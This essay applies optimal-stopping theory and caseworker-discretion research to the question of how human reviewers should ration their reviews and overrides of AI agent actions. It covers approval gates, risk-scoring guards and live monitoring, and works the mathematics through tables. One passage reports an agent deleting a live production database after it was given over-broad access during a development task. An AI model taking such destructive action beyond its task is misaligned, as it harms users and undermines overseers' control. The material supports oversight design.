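# When should human reviewers override an AI agent? Spending a limited number of interventions when harms may be heavy-tailed

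## Override budgets in public services and in the review of AI agents

Human oversight of AI agents means that people watch what autonomous software does and step in when it is about to cause harm. They can usually check only a small share of its actions. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, such as editing files, sending messages, changing settings and paying invoices, and its staff have time to examine 50 of them, or one in 200. Late in the afternoon, an agent proposes to change the access rights on a shared folder, and the reviewer has six examinations left. The request looks somewhat risky, though most requests like it turn out to be harmless. She can examine this one, or let it through and keep all six examinations for something worse that may not come up before evening.

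Public agencies have faced this choice for much longer than reviewers of AI agents have. A caseworker in a homelessness service can depart from the official rule for some families but not all, and each exception leaves one fewer for later families, who might need it more. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) shows that the caseworker should make an exception only when its benefit exceeds a cutoff that changes with the time and the number of exceptions left. Whether the same rule suits the review of AI agents depends on how similar the two jobs are.

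### Rules, discretion and scarcity

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to teachers, police officers, social workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public directly and decide what each person gets. Officials higher up write the rules and set benefit levels, but frontline workers have discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to the person in front of them. Lipsky argued that their decisions add up to the policy the public experiences.

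Lipsky argues that better rules can't replace workers' discretion because many situations are too complicated to script, such as a police officer stepping into a hostile encounter. The public also wants both equal treatment and flexibility for special circumstances. Discretion also helps workers keep their self-respect and clients believe that workers can help them. Adding rules can backfire, as it did when welfare regulations grew so long and contradictory that staff could enforce them only selectively. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the same tension between consistency and flexibility in agencies that now use software to score their cases. The score is meant to make decisions consistent, and the worker is there to notice when it does not fit the case.

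The default is what happens if nobody steps in. For a caseworker, it is whatever the policy or the score prescribes, and an override is a decision to replace it. Overrides can be scarce. Lipsky describes public defenders who pick a few cases to push to trial and settle the rest as best they can. Legal services lawyers in his account were responsible for 80 to 100 clients and actively worked on about a dozen.

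Pokharel and colleagues say that overrides are limited by downstream resources such as housing places, by managers' oversight, and by how much an office can handle. In the service they model, a household normally gets a place in an emergency shelter, but a caseworker can override that and assign transitional housing, which is more stable and much scarcer. Once the transitional places are full, a caseworker who correctly judges that another family needs one cannot assign it.

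Scrutiny by managers is a softer limit. The State of Minnesota's *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy (Draft)* lets staff who assess offenders with a standard risk score override that score with approval and a written reason, but overrides in more than 10 percent of cases should prompt an investigation. Another draft by the State of Minnesota (2024) sets the threshold at 20 percent. Neither threshold forbids further overrides, but both discourage them because somebody may ask about them.

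Time is the remaining limit, and workers ration it without a formula. Lipsky noticed that people whose workload surges unpredictably hold some time back. Police officers finish a call, then delay reporting in until they have caught up on paperwork, and the dispatcher tacitly allows it. A worker who admits to finishing early gets another assignment. Saving capacity for a bad hour is therefore an old idea, and the 2026 model adds a way to calculate how much to save.

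Lipsky observes that adding staff may not end a shortage, because demand grows to meet supply. He compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each added lane attracted enough drivers to restore the jam. Similarly, a company that doubles its reviewers may well run more agents. Lipsky also observes that people use discretion for their own purposes. When Boston's housing authority adopted a strict assignment rule in 1968 to integrate its projects, employees stretched the emergency exceptions for applicants they favored. A rule to override an agent when the benefit is large would leave similar room for discretion, because it doesn't specify who measures the benefit.

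### What an AI agent is, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is, roughly, a language model connected to tools and running in a loop. It receives a goal, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, divides an agent into four parts: a goal, a component that generates courses of action while the agent runs, a memory that persists between interactions, and an interface through which the agent acts and observes. The second part causes most of the difficulty for oversight, because engineers cannot inspect an agent's steps before it runs, as they can with an ordinary program. For this reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot cover every failure and that people have to supervise agents during execution.

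There are four usual places for a person in this process.

When an agent needs approval before an action, the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and proceeds accordingly (*Agent-Native Applications*, 2026). In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found some form of runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they analyzed. This approach gives reviewers strong control but demands a lot of their attention. A single request to a coding agent, such as reorganizing the code that handles logins, can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command or call to another service.

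**Automated screening with referral to a person.** Software checks every action and refers only some to a person. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a guard that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions below a set score go ahead and the others wait for a human. A referral can also come from the agent when it is uncertain, or from the software that coordinates several agents when costs mount up or behavior looks unusual.

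In **live monitoring**, a person watches the agent as it works and can pause or stop it. This suits long jobs in which the problem lies in the sequence of steps and no single step looks alarming. The weakness of live monitoring is that a person may be too slow to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents can operate at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes with subagents, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an action is irreversible.

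**Inspection afterwards** means that a person reads the log or the finished product once the agent has acted. This does not delay the agent, but any harm has already happened, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that agents make errors that checking the output does not reveal.

When a person reviews an agent's work matters as much as which action they review. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues report that the cause was an over-broad configuration, which gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task. Requiring a person to approve the deletion command could have prevented the loss, whereas an inspection the next day could only have started the repairs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a subtler case in which someone approves a high-level plan but cannot catch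 a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out. If the agent asks for approval only after an irreversible step, the person can no longer prevent it.

For the company with 10,000 actions a day, the natural arrangement is screening plus approval. Software scores every action and refers 50 to a person, who examines them. At nine minutes each, the reviews take seven and a half hours.

### Counting overrides and counting reviews

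Set side by side, the two jobs look like this.

| | Caseworker | Reviewer of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The household gets what the policy prescribes | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Observed beforehand | The case, and how much an exception would help | A risk score and some context |
| Scarce | Exceptions: housing places, managers' tolerance, time | Attention: careful examinations per day |
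| Cost of an error | A scarce place goes to a household that gains less from it | A harmful action goes through, or a harmless one waits or fails |

The most important difference is in the rows on observation and scarcity. In the model of Pokharel and colleagues, the worker sees how much an override would improve the outcome before deciding whether to use one. The budget counts only overrides, so a caseworker who studies a file and leaves the default in place uses none of it.

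The budget of a person reviewing an AI agent is mostly a limit on reviews, because examining an action takes attention whether or not the reviewer blocks it. Suppose that five of the day's 50 referred actions deserve blocking. The reviewer overrides five and approves 45, which uses up her budget even though the software would have let her block all 50. Turan compares two imaginary guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to its reviewer and one that refers 500. The second guard's harmless referrals draw on the attention that the reviewer will need for the dangerous one, so it may not be as safe as it seems.

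An organization should therefore count reviews and overrides separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, risk tier and time period, and lists the override rate as one of several separate things to track. An override rate of one in ten gives some indication of how well the screening picks its cases, but it doesn't measure how much attention reviewers have left.

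Interventions on agents also cause harm. Blocking a valid payment annoys a supplier, and a company that constantly interrupts its agents loses much of the benefit of having them. For an agent, the gain from an intervention is therefore the harm it averts minus the harm it causes. The harm caused lowers the value of each block but does not fix the number of blocks reviewers can make.

A cutoff is the smallest gain that justifies spending one unit of budget now. It is harder to apply when reviewing an AI agent. The caseworker knows the gain in advance and can compare it with the cutoff, but the reviewer of an AI agent has to spend the unit to find out what the gain is. Before the review she has only the score, so she has to apply the cutoff to a guess.

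Human review may also be ineffective. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from most of the research that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He fears that such oversight makes faulty systems seem legitimate, and he wants agencies to produce evidence that it works before they rely on it. His cases involve government scores rather than AI agents, but the objection applies to both. Careful selection of the 50 actions to review helps very little if a tired reviewer approves the dangerous one anyway.

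### Why the size of the rare harms matters

Turan evaluates his guard by assigning 50 penalty points when it allows an action it should have blocked, 5 when it allows one that needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm, when it refers a harmless action to a person. He chose these numbers himself, and they sensibly treat a miss as worse than an interruption. But a flat 50 treats leaking a minor password and wiping a customer database as equally harmful. For a reviewer with six reviews left, the difference between those two harms may matter more than the average.

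The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its rare, large values. In a light tail, very large values are extremely unlikely. If harms follow an exponential distribution, the standard example of a light tail, about one action in 22,000 does more than ten times the average harm, and about one in 485 million does more than twenty times. In a power-law tail, the chance that a harm exceeds *x* falls like *x* to the power −α, where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, doubling *x* divides that chance by about 2.8, however large *x* already is. "Heavy-tailed" here means having a power-law tail, so that rare cases carry a large share of the total.

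If the company picks its 50 reviews perfectly, they cover the worst 0.5 percent of actions. With exponential harms, the worst fraction *p* of actions accounts for a share *p*(1 − ln *p*) of all harm, or about 3 percent here. With power-law harms above some minimum, the share is *p* to the power (1 − 1/α), or about 17 percent for α = 1.5. Fifty reviews chosen at random would cover 0.5 percent of the harm in either case, so perfect selection covers about 6 times as much as random selection when harms are exponential and 34 times as much when they follow the power law. The single worst action in 10,000 accounts for a tenth of a percent of exponential harm and nearly 5 percent of power-law harm.

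The concentration grows quickly as α falls. At α = 1.1, the worst 0.5 percent of actions account for about 62 percent of the harm. At α of 1 or less, the average harm is infinite, even if every individual harm is finite. If α = 1 and the smallest harm is $1, harms between $1 and $10 add a certain amount to the average. Harms between $10 and $100 are ten times rarer and ten times larger, so they add the same amount again. Each further tenfold band also adds that amount, so the total grows without limit. A company with such harms can still average last year's losses, but the average never settles as more losses are added, because eventually a new loss outweighs much of the record.

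Pokharel and colleagues find that overrides should be saved for rare cases when gains are heavy-tailed, and used early and routinely when gains are light-tailed. Their proof assumes that the average gain is finite and that each gain is independent of earlier ones, and their caseworker sees the gain before using an override. A reviewer of AI agents can't count on any of these conditions. It is therefore unclear whether the caseworker's rule applies to AI agents and, if it doesn't, what a reviewer with six reviews left should do instead.

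## The caseworker's rule: override only above a cutoff that moves with time and remaining budget

The caseworker's rule comes from a model whose smallest case can be worked out by hand. Pokharel and colleagues divide time into *T* periods. Two households arrive in each period, but only one can get the better service, such as a place in transitional housing. The official policy gives it to the household in greater need. The worker may give it to the other household instead, at most *K* times over the *T* periods.

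Need and benefit can come apart. A family in the worst trouble may do little better in transitional housing than in a shelter, while a family in less trouble may get back on its feet there. The improvement is the amount by which the better service helps a household. Write I_m for the improvement of the household that the policy serves, and I_M for the improvement of the one that it passes over. The gain from an override is then

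Δ = (I_M − I_m)+

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. If the policy's household would improve by 4 points on some scale of wellbeing and the other by 11, the gain is 7. If the numbers are the other way round, the gain is zero and the worker leaves the default in place.

In the model, the two improvements are independent draws from the same distribution, so need doesn't predict benefit and the policy picks the household that benefits more half the time. This is a strong assumption, because in a real service the neediest families probably benefit more on average. The policy would then be right more often, and worthwhile overrides would be rarer. Pokharel and colleagues write their formulas for any probability *p* that the policy is already right, but two independent draws from a continuous distribution always give *p* = ½.

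The worker knows the distribution of improvements and sees both households' improvements before deciding, but cannot return to an earlier case. She aims to maximize the total improvement over all *T* periods.

### What a saved override is worth

Let V(τ, k) be the largest total improvement the worker can expect with τ periods left, counting the current one, and *k* overrides left. V is zero when no periods are left. With no overrides left, the worker gets the policy's average improvement, μ, in each remaining period, so V(τ, 0) = τμ.

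In every other state she has two options. If she follows the policy, she gets the default improvement now and enters the next period with all *k* overrides. If she overrides, she gets Δ on top of the default improvement, but enters the next period with *k* − 1. Taking the better option for each possible gain, and averaging over the gains, gives

V(τ, k) = μ + E[max{V(τ−1, k), Δ + V(τ−1, k−1)}]

where E means the average. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for problems in which a choice today changes the options tomorrow. It defines each value through the values with one period fewer, so one solves it backward from the last period.

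Overriding is the better option when Δ + V(τ−1, k−1) is at least V(τ−1, k), which is to say when

Δ ≥ V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1).

The right-hand side is the cutoff. Both of its terms cover the same future periods, starting with the next one, but in the first term the worker has one more override. The difference is therefore the average future gain from one more override, if she uses it as well as she can. If that gain is 9 points, she would do worse by using the override today for a gain of 7.

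For calculation it helps to subtract the improvement that the policy delivers anyway. Let W(τ, k) = V(τ, k) − τμ, the part of the total that comes from having overrides. The subtraction cancels in the cutoff, and the equation becomes

W(τ, k) = W(τ−1, k) + E[(Δ − cutoff)+].

Each extra period adds only the expected excess of its gain over the cutoff. With this version one can fill in a table by hand. Suppose that improvements follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 points. The cutoffs, in points, are then:

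| Periods left | 1 override left | 2 overrides left | 3 overrides left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The cutoff rises with the time left, because a longer wait offers more chances of a large gain. It falls with the number of overrides left, because the worker will use an extra override on a less valuable case. Bray (2019) likewise observes in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* that an employer does not become pickier when there are more places to fill. Once there are as many overrides left as periods, the cutoff is zero and the worker should override whenever the gain is positive.

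A gain of 7 points justifies an override with six periods and two overrides left, but not with three periods and one override left. Two families in the same position can therefore get different treatment because one of them came at a worse moment. Lipsky's public wanted both equal treatment and flexibility, and this rule gives up some equal treatment for a larger total gain. An agency that adopts it can expect complaints about the unequal treatment, and few families will like being told that it had only one exception left, even when that is true.

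The cutoff depends on the past only through the number of overrides already used. A worker who wasted three overrides on Monday faces the same cutoff on Tuesday as a colleague who used three well, so being extra strict to make up for Monday would be a second mistake.

The company with 10,000 agent actions and 50 reviews could fill in the same kind of table, with 10,000 rows and 50 columns. A computer can easily do the arithmetic, but the company would first need to know the distribution of gains, which is hard.

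### Two periods and one override

The smallest case with a real choice has two periods and one override (*T* = 2, *K* = 1). In the last period the worker has nothing to save her override for, so if she still has it, she uses it on any positive gain. A saved override is therefore worth E[Δ], the average gain with zeros included, and this is the cutoff in the first period.

Exponential improvements with average *b* make this easy to work out. Half the time the household that the policy passes over would improve less, and the gain is zero. The other half of the time it would improve more, and the amount by which it does so again follows an exponential distribution with average *b*, because an exponential quantity that has already passed some level exceeds it by an amount with the same distribution as before. The average gain is therefore *b*/2. The chance that the first gain exceeds *b*/2 is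 ½ × e^(−1/2), or about 0.303, so the worker waits with probability

1 − ½e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.697.

With an average improvement of 10 points, the cutoff in the table is 5.0 points. In half of all first periods, overriding would bring no gain. In about another 20 percent, it would bring a gain of less than 5 points, so the worker does not override.

A worker who takes the first positive gain she sees can expect 7.5 points, while one who applies the cutoff can expect 8.0. Someone who could see both periods in advance and always picked the larger gain would average 8.75, so the cutoff recovers a bit over 40 percent of what foresight would add.

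The cautious worker also leaves her override unused more often, about 35 percent of the time compared with 25 percent for the eager worker, because she sometimes passes up a small gain and then has no positive gain in the second period. An unused override is therefore weak evidence that a worker was too careful. A manager who treats every unused override as waste will push workers toward the eager rule and a lower total.

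### Why the units drop out

Pokharel and colleagues' main theorem is that the probability of an override stays the same when every improvement is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same amount added to it. This holds in any state and for any horizon and budget. The improvements then have the form *a* + *sX*, where *X* has some fixed distribution, *s* is the positive multiplier, and *a* is the amount added. Distributions related in this way form a location-scale family. For example, measuring stable housing in days instead of weeks multiplies *s* by seven, and adding the same bonus to every household's improvement changes *a*.

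The proof needs only a few steps.

1. The gain is a difference between two improvements, so *a* cancels and *s* comes out in front: Δ = *s*(X_M − X_m)+. Call this *sZ*. The distribution of *Z* depends on neither *a* nor *s*.
2. With no periods left, W(0, k) = 0, which is *s* times zero.
3. Suppose that with τ − 1 periods left, W(τ−1, k) equals *s* times some number w(τ−1, k) that depends on neither *a* nor *s*, for every *k*. Then W(τ, k) is the average of max{*s*·w(τ−1, k), *sZ* + *s*·w(τ−1, k−1)}. Since *s* is positive, it does not affect which of the two is larger and moves outside the average. What remains inside is free of *a* and *s*, so W(τ, k) also equals *s* times such a number. By induction this holds for every number of periods.
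4. The cutoff is a difference between two values of W, so it equals *s* times a number θ that is free of *a* and *s*. The worker overrides when *sZ* ≥ *sθ*, which is the same as *Z* ≥ θ. The *s* has gone.

Simulations match the proof. When Pokharel and colleagues multiplied lognormal improvements by five in the two-period case, the cutoff rose from 0.856 to 4.288 and the worker still waited with probability 0.736. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, stated the theorem for two periods and one override, and the November version proves it for the general case.

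If every case becomes ten times as important, the worker should not override more often, although this is counterintuitive. The cases she is saving her overrides for have also become ten times as important, so the choice between using an override now and saving it for later doesn't change. Higher stakes are still a good reason to ask for a bigger budget.

The theorem has several conditions, and it is worth seeing where each one does its work.

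The rule requires gains in different periods to be independent. The Bellman equation uses a single number for the value of the future, whatever gain the worker has just seen. If a large gain today made large gains tomorrow more likely, that number and the cutoff would depend on recent gains as well as on time and budget.

The method works only if the average improvement is finite. In the two-period case the cutoff is an average, so an infinite average makes the cutoff infinite. Following the rule would then mean passing up every first-period gain, however large, which is plainly a bad policy.

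The worker has a hard limit of *K* overrides and can't get another by asking. This assumption fits a full housing program better than it fits the soft limits in Minnesota's draft policies. The induction would still work if overrides were added on a schedule fixed in advance.

The rule assumes the caseworker knows the gain from an override before she decides. If she has only an estimate, she can still compare it with a cutoff, but she has to compute that cutoff from the distribution of her estimates. Poor estimates will also worsen her later choices, so when she has one override left, saving it is worth less and the cutoff is lower.

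The part of the theorem about *a* requires two households, because a shift cancels only when it affects both. A reviewer deciding whether to block an agent's action has no second household. If the harm she averts and the harm her intervention causes both double, the probability of intervening stays the same, by the same proof. If the harms double but the loss from an interruption does not, some interventions that were not worthwhile become so, which changes the shape of the distribution of gains and can change the probability.

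### How the distribution of gains changes the waiting

Since units don't matter, any difference in how often a worker should override in a given state must come from the shape of the distribution. The theorem does not establish which shapes call for more waiting, so Pokharel and colleagues simulated the two-period case. They drew a million pairs of improvements from each of several distributions and estimated how often the worker keeps her override in the first period.

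In the table, a Weibull distribution's tail falls off more slowly than an exponential one when its shape parameter is below 1, and faster when it is above 1. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, and σ measures the spread of that curve. The Pareto distribution is a pure power law.

| Distribution of improvements | Cutoff, with the average improvement set to 1 | Probability of waiting |
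|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 1.5 | 0.371 | 0.668 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.678 |
| Exponential | 0.500 | 0.697 |
| Weibull, shape 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.721 |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 0.637 | 0.732 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 0.711 | 0.802 |
| Pareto, shape 1.05 | 0.909 | about 0.962 |

Within each family of distributions, the caseworker waits more under the version with more of its total in rare large values. For the Weibull pair, the chance of overriding in the first period falls from 33 percent under the lighter distribution to 28 percent under the heavier one. A gain of 0.5 is large enough for an override only under the lighter distribution. Rare, very large gains raise the average without changing the typical gain much, and because the cutoff rises with the average, most gains fall below it.

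In the two-period case, the cutoff is half the average gap between two randomly chosen improvements. Dividing this cutoff by the average improvement gives the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. An exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of one half, which is why the cutoff is 0.5. The more unequally improvements are spread across households, the larger a gain has to be, relative to the average, before the worker should take it.

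Pokharel and colleagues warn that their estimates for extreme distributions can be unstable, since a Pareto distribution with shape 1.05 has infinite variance. Their estimate of the waiting probability in the Pareto row was 0.919 in the February version and 0.962 in the November version. The exact value can be calculated. If the smallest possible improvement is 1, the cutoff for a Pareto distribution with shape α is α/((α−1)(2α−1)), which is about 19.1 at α = 1.05 (the 0.909 in the table is this cutoff divided by the average improvement of 21). Integrating with that cutoff gives a waiting probability of about 0.962, so the November estimate is right.

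A cutoff of about 8 would give the earlier figure. A million draws will typically produce an estimate that low, because about half of the average comes from improvements that occur less than once in a million draws. Anyone who estimates a cutoff from a log of past incidents faces the same problem with far fewer records, and will usually also set the cutoff too low and run out of budget too early.

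In the two-period case, a worker facing light tails is about equally likely to use her override in either period, while with the Pareto distribution she almost always holds it for the second. "Use the override early when tails are light" is therefore too strong a summary of the two-period results. She overrides in the first period with probability 1 − ψ, where ψ is the probability of waiting. She overrides in the second with probability ψ/2, since she must have kept her override and then has a positive gain half the time. The two probabilities are equal at ψ = ⅔. The exponential distribution is light-tailed but has a ψ above ⅔, so the probabilities are 30 percent in the first period and 35 percent in the second. For a gamma distribution with almost no relative spread, Pokharel and colleagues give a ψ of 0.655, just below ⅔, so the probabilities are about 34 percent and 33 percent.

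(The February version put the dividing line in the wrong place, at one third when *p* = ½, which every distribution clears. It also described 0.655 as the lowest possible probability of waiting. The November version corrects both. Uniform improvements, where every value between two limits is equally likely, give about 0.653.)

There is a proof that only the shape matters, but heavier tails have been shown to bring more waiting only in numerical examples. Nobody has proved that this holds in general, and Pokharel and colleagues don't claim it does. Their formal statement about tails assumes that ψ rises with tail thickness in the family under discussion.

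A heavier tail does not always mean more waiting when the distributions come from different families. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the exact calculation gives a waiting probability of about 0.784. The lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5 gives 0.802, although its tail is eventually lighter than that of any power law. In a made-up example, 99 households in 100 would improve by between 0 and 1 point, and the hundredth by 100 points. This distribution has no heavy tail, because no improvement can exceed 100 points. But the cutoff is about 1.15 points, which only the hundredth household clears, so the worker waits 99 percent of the time.

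Waiting makes sense, then, when a few cases hold much of the total gain. A power law with a small α is one way for that to happen. Within the Pareto family, the probability of waiting rises as α falls, as expected, from about 0.75 at α = 3 to 0.78 at α = 2 and 0.83 at α = 1.5. But somebody setting a rule for AI agents can't choose a cutoff from an estimate of α alone. She also needs to know how common the middling harms are, the ones that a reviewer could reasonably stop today or let pass. The tail matters more over longer horizons because there is more time for a very rare case to turn up.

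### Older versions of the problem

The cutoff rule is much older than its application to caseworkers and belongs to the theory of optimal stopping, which studies when to stop looking and take what is on offer. In the best-known example, the secretary problem, an employer interviews applicants one at a time and has to accept or reject each on the spot. In the classic form, the goal is to maximize the chance of hiring the single best applicant. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) reports that Arthur Cayley in 1875 and Leo Moser in 1956 studied a version closer to the caseworker's problem, in which the employer wants to maximize the expected ability of the person hired.

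Arlotto and Gurvich let the employer hire *k* of *n* applicants. This is the caseworker's problem, with gains in place of abilities and overrides in place of hires. An appendix to their paper contains the same Bellman equation and the same cutoff, which is the value of continuing the search with all the remaining places minus its value with one place fewer. They also prove that the cutoff doesn't depend on the abilities of the people already hired. The same mathematics describes an airline selling a fixed number of seats to customers who pay different fares. In *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*, Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2019) solve a wide class of such problems by reducing them to one that Derman, Lieberman and Ross solved in 1972, in which tasks arrive one by one and each must be assigned to one of a fixed set of workers.

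Pokharel and colleagues add to the older literature by treating discretion as a budget and the gain as a comparison between two households, and by proving the theorem about units. Only the older literature measures how much a simpler rule would lose.

Arlotto and Gurvich compare rules by their regret, the expected shortfall against an employer who could see all the applicants before choosing. When abilities can take only a limited number of values, an employer who adjusts decisions to the ratio of places left to applicants left can keep the regret below a fixed bound, however many applicants there are. An employer who fixes the chances of acceptance in advance generally has a regret that grows like the square root of the number of applicants. Such rules tend to accept too many people early and run out of places. A cutoff on an agent's risk score that stays fixed all day is a rule of this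 kind.

Bray studies abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and finds that the best possible regret grows very slowly, like the logarithm of *n*. A simple rule achieves this rate. When *k* places and *n* applicants are left, the employer accepts the next applicant if he is in the top *k*/*n* of the population, then recalculates. With 50 places and 10,000 applicants, the employer starts by accepting only the top half percent, and the total expected shortfall is below 1.2, where a perfect applicant counts as 1. The employer makes many wrong choices, but nearly all are between applicants of almost equal ability, so each adds little to the shortfall. This reasoning would fail for very large harms, because the gap between the worst action and the next worst can be enormous.

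In a related problem, the dynamic and stochastic knapsack, arriving items take up different amounts of capacity. *Logarithmic regret in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem with equal rewards* (2018) treats the case where all items are worth the same and only their sizes differ. Its near-optimal rule accepts an item if its size is below a threshold that depends on the time and capacity left. Each of a caseworker's exceptions uses one unit of budget, so she doesn't need to account for size. A reviewer of AI agents may need to, because reading a one-line command takes less time than tracing a change through forty files. Her cutoff would then apply to the gain she expects per minute of review.

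## How people spend a limited number of overrides in practice

The cutoff rule describes what a worker should do. Evidence about what people actually do comes from a homelessness service and from professional sport. In the homelessness service, nobody wrote down the override budget or measured the gains from overriding. In sport, the rules set the budget and camera footage shows who was right.

### Overrides in the St. Louis records

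Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with the records of the homelessness service in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing on their own judgment, without a scoring formula, so there was no official default and the researchers had to reconstruct one. They trained a decision tree, which sorts households through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict each placement from 34 features of the household. They limited the tree to four questions per household, so it could capture only the office's broad habits. They treated its prediction as the default and counted an override whenever a caseworker's placement differed from it.

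These overrides are either upgrades, in which the caseworker gives transitional housing when the tree predicts a shelter, or the reverse, which the researchers call rationing. Only upgrades use up the budget in the model, since rationing saves a scarce place for somebody else.

An "override" here is a departure from what caseworkers in the same office usually did. Some departures probably involve something that the tree missed but any caseworker would have noticed. The main estimates stayed within their 95 percent confidence intervals when the researchers varied the tree's depth from two to six. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of four questions, but it doesn't address facts missing from the 34 features.

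The researchers related each day's share of overrides to the number of households that had left each kind of housing in the previous seven days, since every exit frees a place. Each exit from transitional housing was associated with 0.952 times the odds of rationing, and each exit from a shelter with 1.026 times the odds. These differences are small, but the number of exits varies a lot from week to week. An increase of one standard deviation in transitional-housing exits (4.4 exits) was associated with 19 percent lower odds of rationing, and the same increase in shelter exits (5.7 exits) with 16 percent higher odds. Upgrades showed the opposite pattern, although their link to transitional-housing exits was weak (1.021 times the odds per exit, with an interval from 0.998 to 1.045).

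So caseworkers sent people where there was room. In the model, a new opening acts like a larger budget and lowers the cutoff. But a caseworker who never planned ahead would also fill places as they opened, so Pokharel and colleagues call the result a consistency check. To show that caseworkers follow the rule, one would need evidence that they held back while they still had places. That requires knowing the gains they passed up, which the records don't contain. Exits of either kind changed the direction of the overrides but barely changed their overall share.

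The odds of an override were 1.244 times as high on Mondays as from Tuesday to Friday (interval 1.074 to 1.440), and lower at weekends (0.762). They were also lower in November and December than in October, when the US federal fiscal year begins. This looks like people spending a fresh budget early, which is the best strategy in the model when very large gains are rare.

Pokharel and colleagues nevertheless treat the pattern as descriptive, because ordinary office routines could produce it. Fewer staff work at weekends, so they may stick to the usual placements and leave harder decisions for Monday. Extra cases on Monday would not alone raise the *share* of overrides, since they add to both placements and overrides, but a different mix of cases could. A household that has waited out the weekend may arrive in worse shape, and staff may then judge that the usual placement is wrong for it. New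 budgets and reporting cycles also begin in October.

There are two more reasons for caution. First, the seasonal pattern is mostly in rationing, which was clearly less common in December, January and June than in October. The upgrade estimates for those months are all compatible with no difference, as is the upgrade estimate for Mondays (1.140). Rationing means saving scarce places, so an October peak in it is hardly evidence of spending them early. Second, in the researchers' simulation of 20 periods and five overrides, a worker facing light-tailed gains spent the overrides at a nearly constant rate, not early.

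### When only mistaken overrides use up the budget

Sport removes much of this guesswork. Since 2006, professional tennis players have been able to challenge an umpire's line call and have a camera system, Hawk-Eye, decide it. At most tournaments in the first years, each player had two challenges per set. In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced a similar system for balls and strikes, the umpire's calls on whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at crossed the strike zone. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses the right to challenge after two incorrect ones, according to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site.

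In both sports, then, a player who is right keeps the challenge. To see what this does to the cutoff rule, let *q* be the probability that the call was wrong and *G* the gain from correcting it. Let C_k be the value of the rest of the game with *k* challenges left. A player who lets the call stand has C_k. A player who challenges gets *G* and still has C_k with probability *q*, and otherwise gets nothing and drops to C_(k−1). The average is

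q(G + C_k) + (1 − q)C_(k−1),

and this is larger than C_k when

qG > (1 − q)L, where L = C_k − C_(k−1).

*L* is the value of having one more challenge later, the same quantity as the caseworker's cutoff. The caseworker loses this value every time she overrides, but a player loses it only when wrong, so a player should challenge only when their confidence *q* is greater than L/(G + L). *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) derived this rule for tennis, and *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to baseball, measuring *G* and *L* in runs.

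Two first-inning calls from different games illustrate this. With two runners on base, Starling Marte took a called third strike that ended the inning. Tracking data showed the pitch was outside the zone, but he didn't challenge. A correction would have gained his team 0.782 runs on average, and a failed challenge would have lost it 0.090, so he needed to be only about 10 percent sure the call was wrong. Nathaniel Lowe challenged the first pitch he saw, with nobody on base, and won. His correction was worth 0.032 runs against a possible loss of 0.085, so he should have been about 73 percent sure. His win doesn't show whether he was.

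In sports, a player loses a challenge only when it fails, so a player who is certain should always challenge, however little is at stake and however few challenges remain. The caseworker in the model is just as certain, but she uses up an override even when she is right, so she should often let a small gain go. Under the sporting rule she would never run out of overrides, because the limit only constrains people who might be wrong.

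The difference can be large. With 0.10 runs at stake at the start of a game, Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculate that a batter on the home team needs a 47 percent chance of success with two challenges left and 61 percent with one. Working backward, a challenge is then worth about 0.09 or 0.16 runs. If the league charged for every challenge at those prices, the first batter would need to be nearly 90 percent sure and the second should never challenge at all. (The prices would fall somewhat too, because a challenge that a team can use only once is worth less.)

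Official limits on override rates can penalize correct overrides. Under Minnesota's draft policy with the 10 percent threshold, an agency that assesses 200 people can make 20 overrides without prompting an investigation. A twenty-first could prompt one even if all 21 were right. Such a limit also restricts staff most when the risk score is performing badly, because that is when they have the most reason to depart from it.

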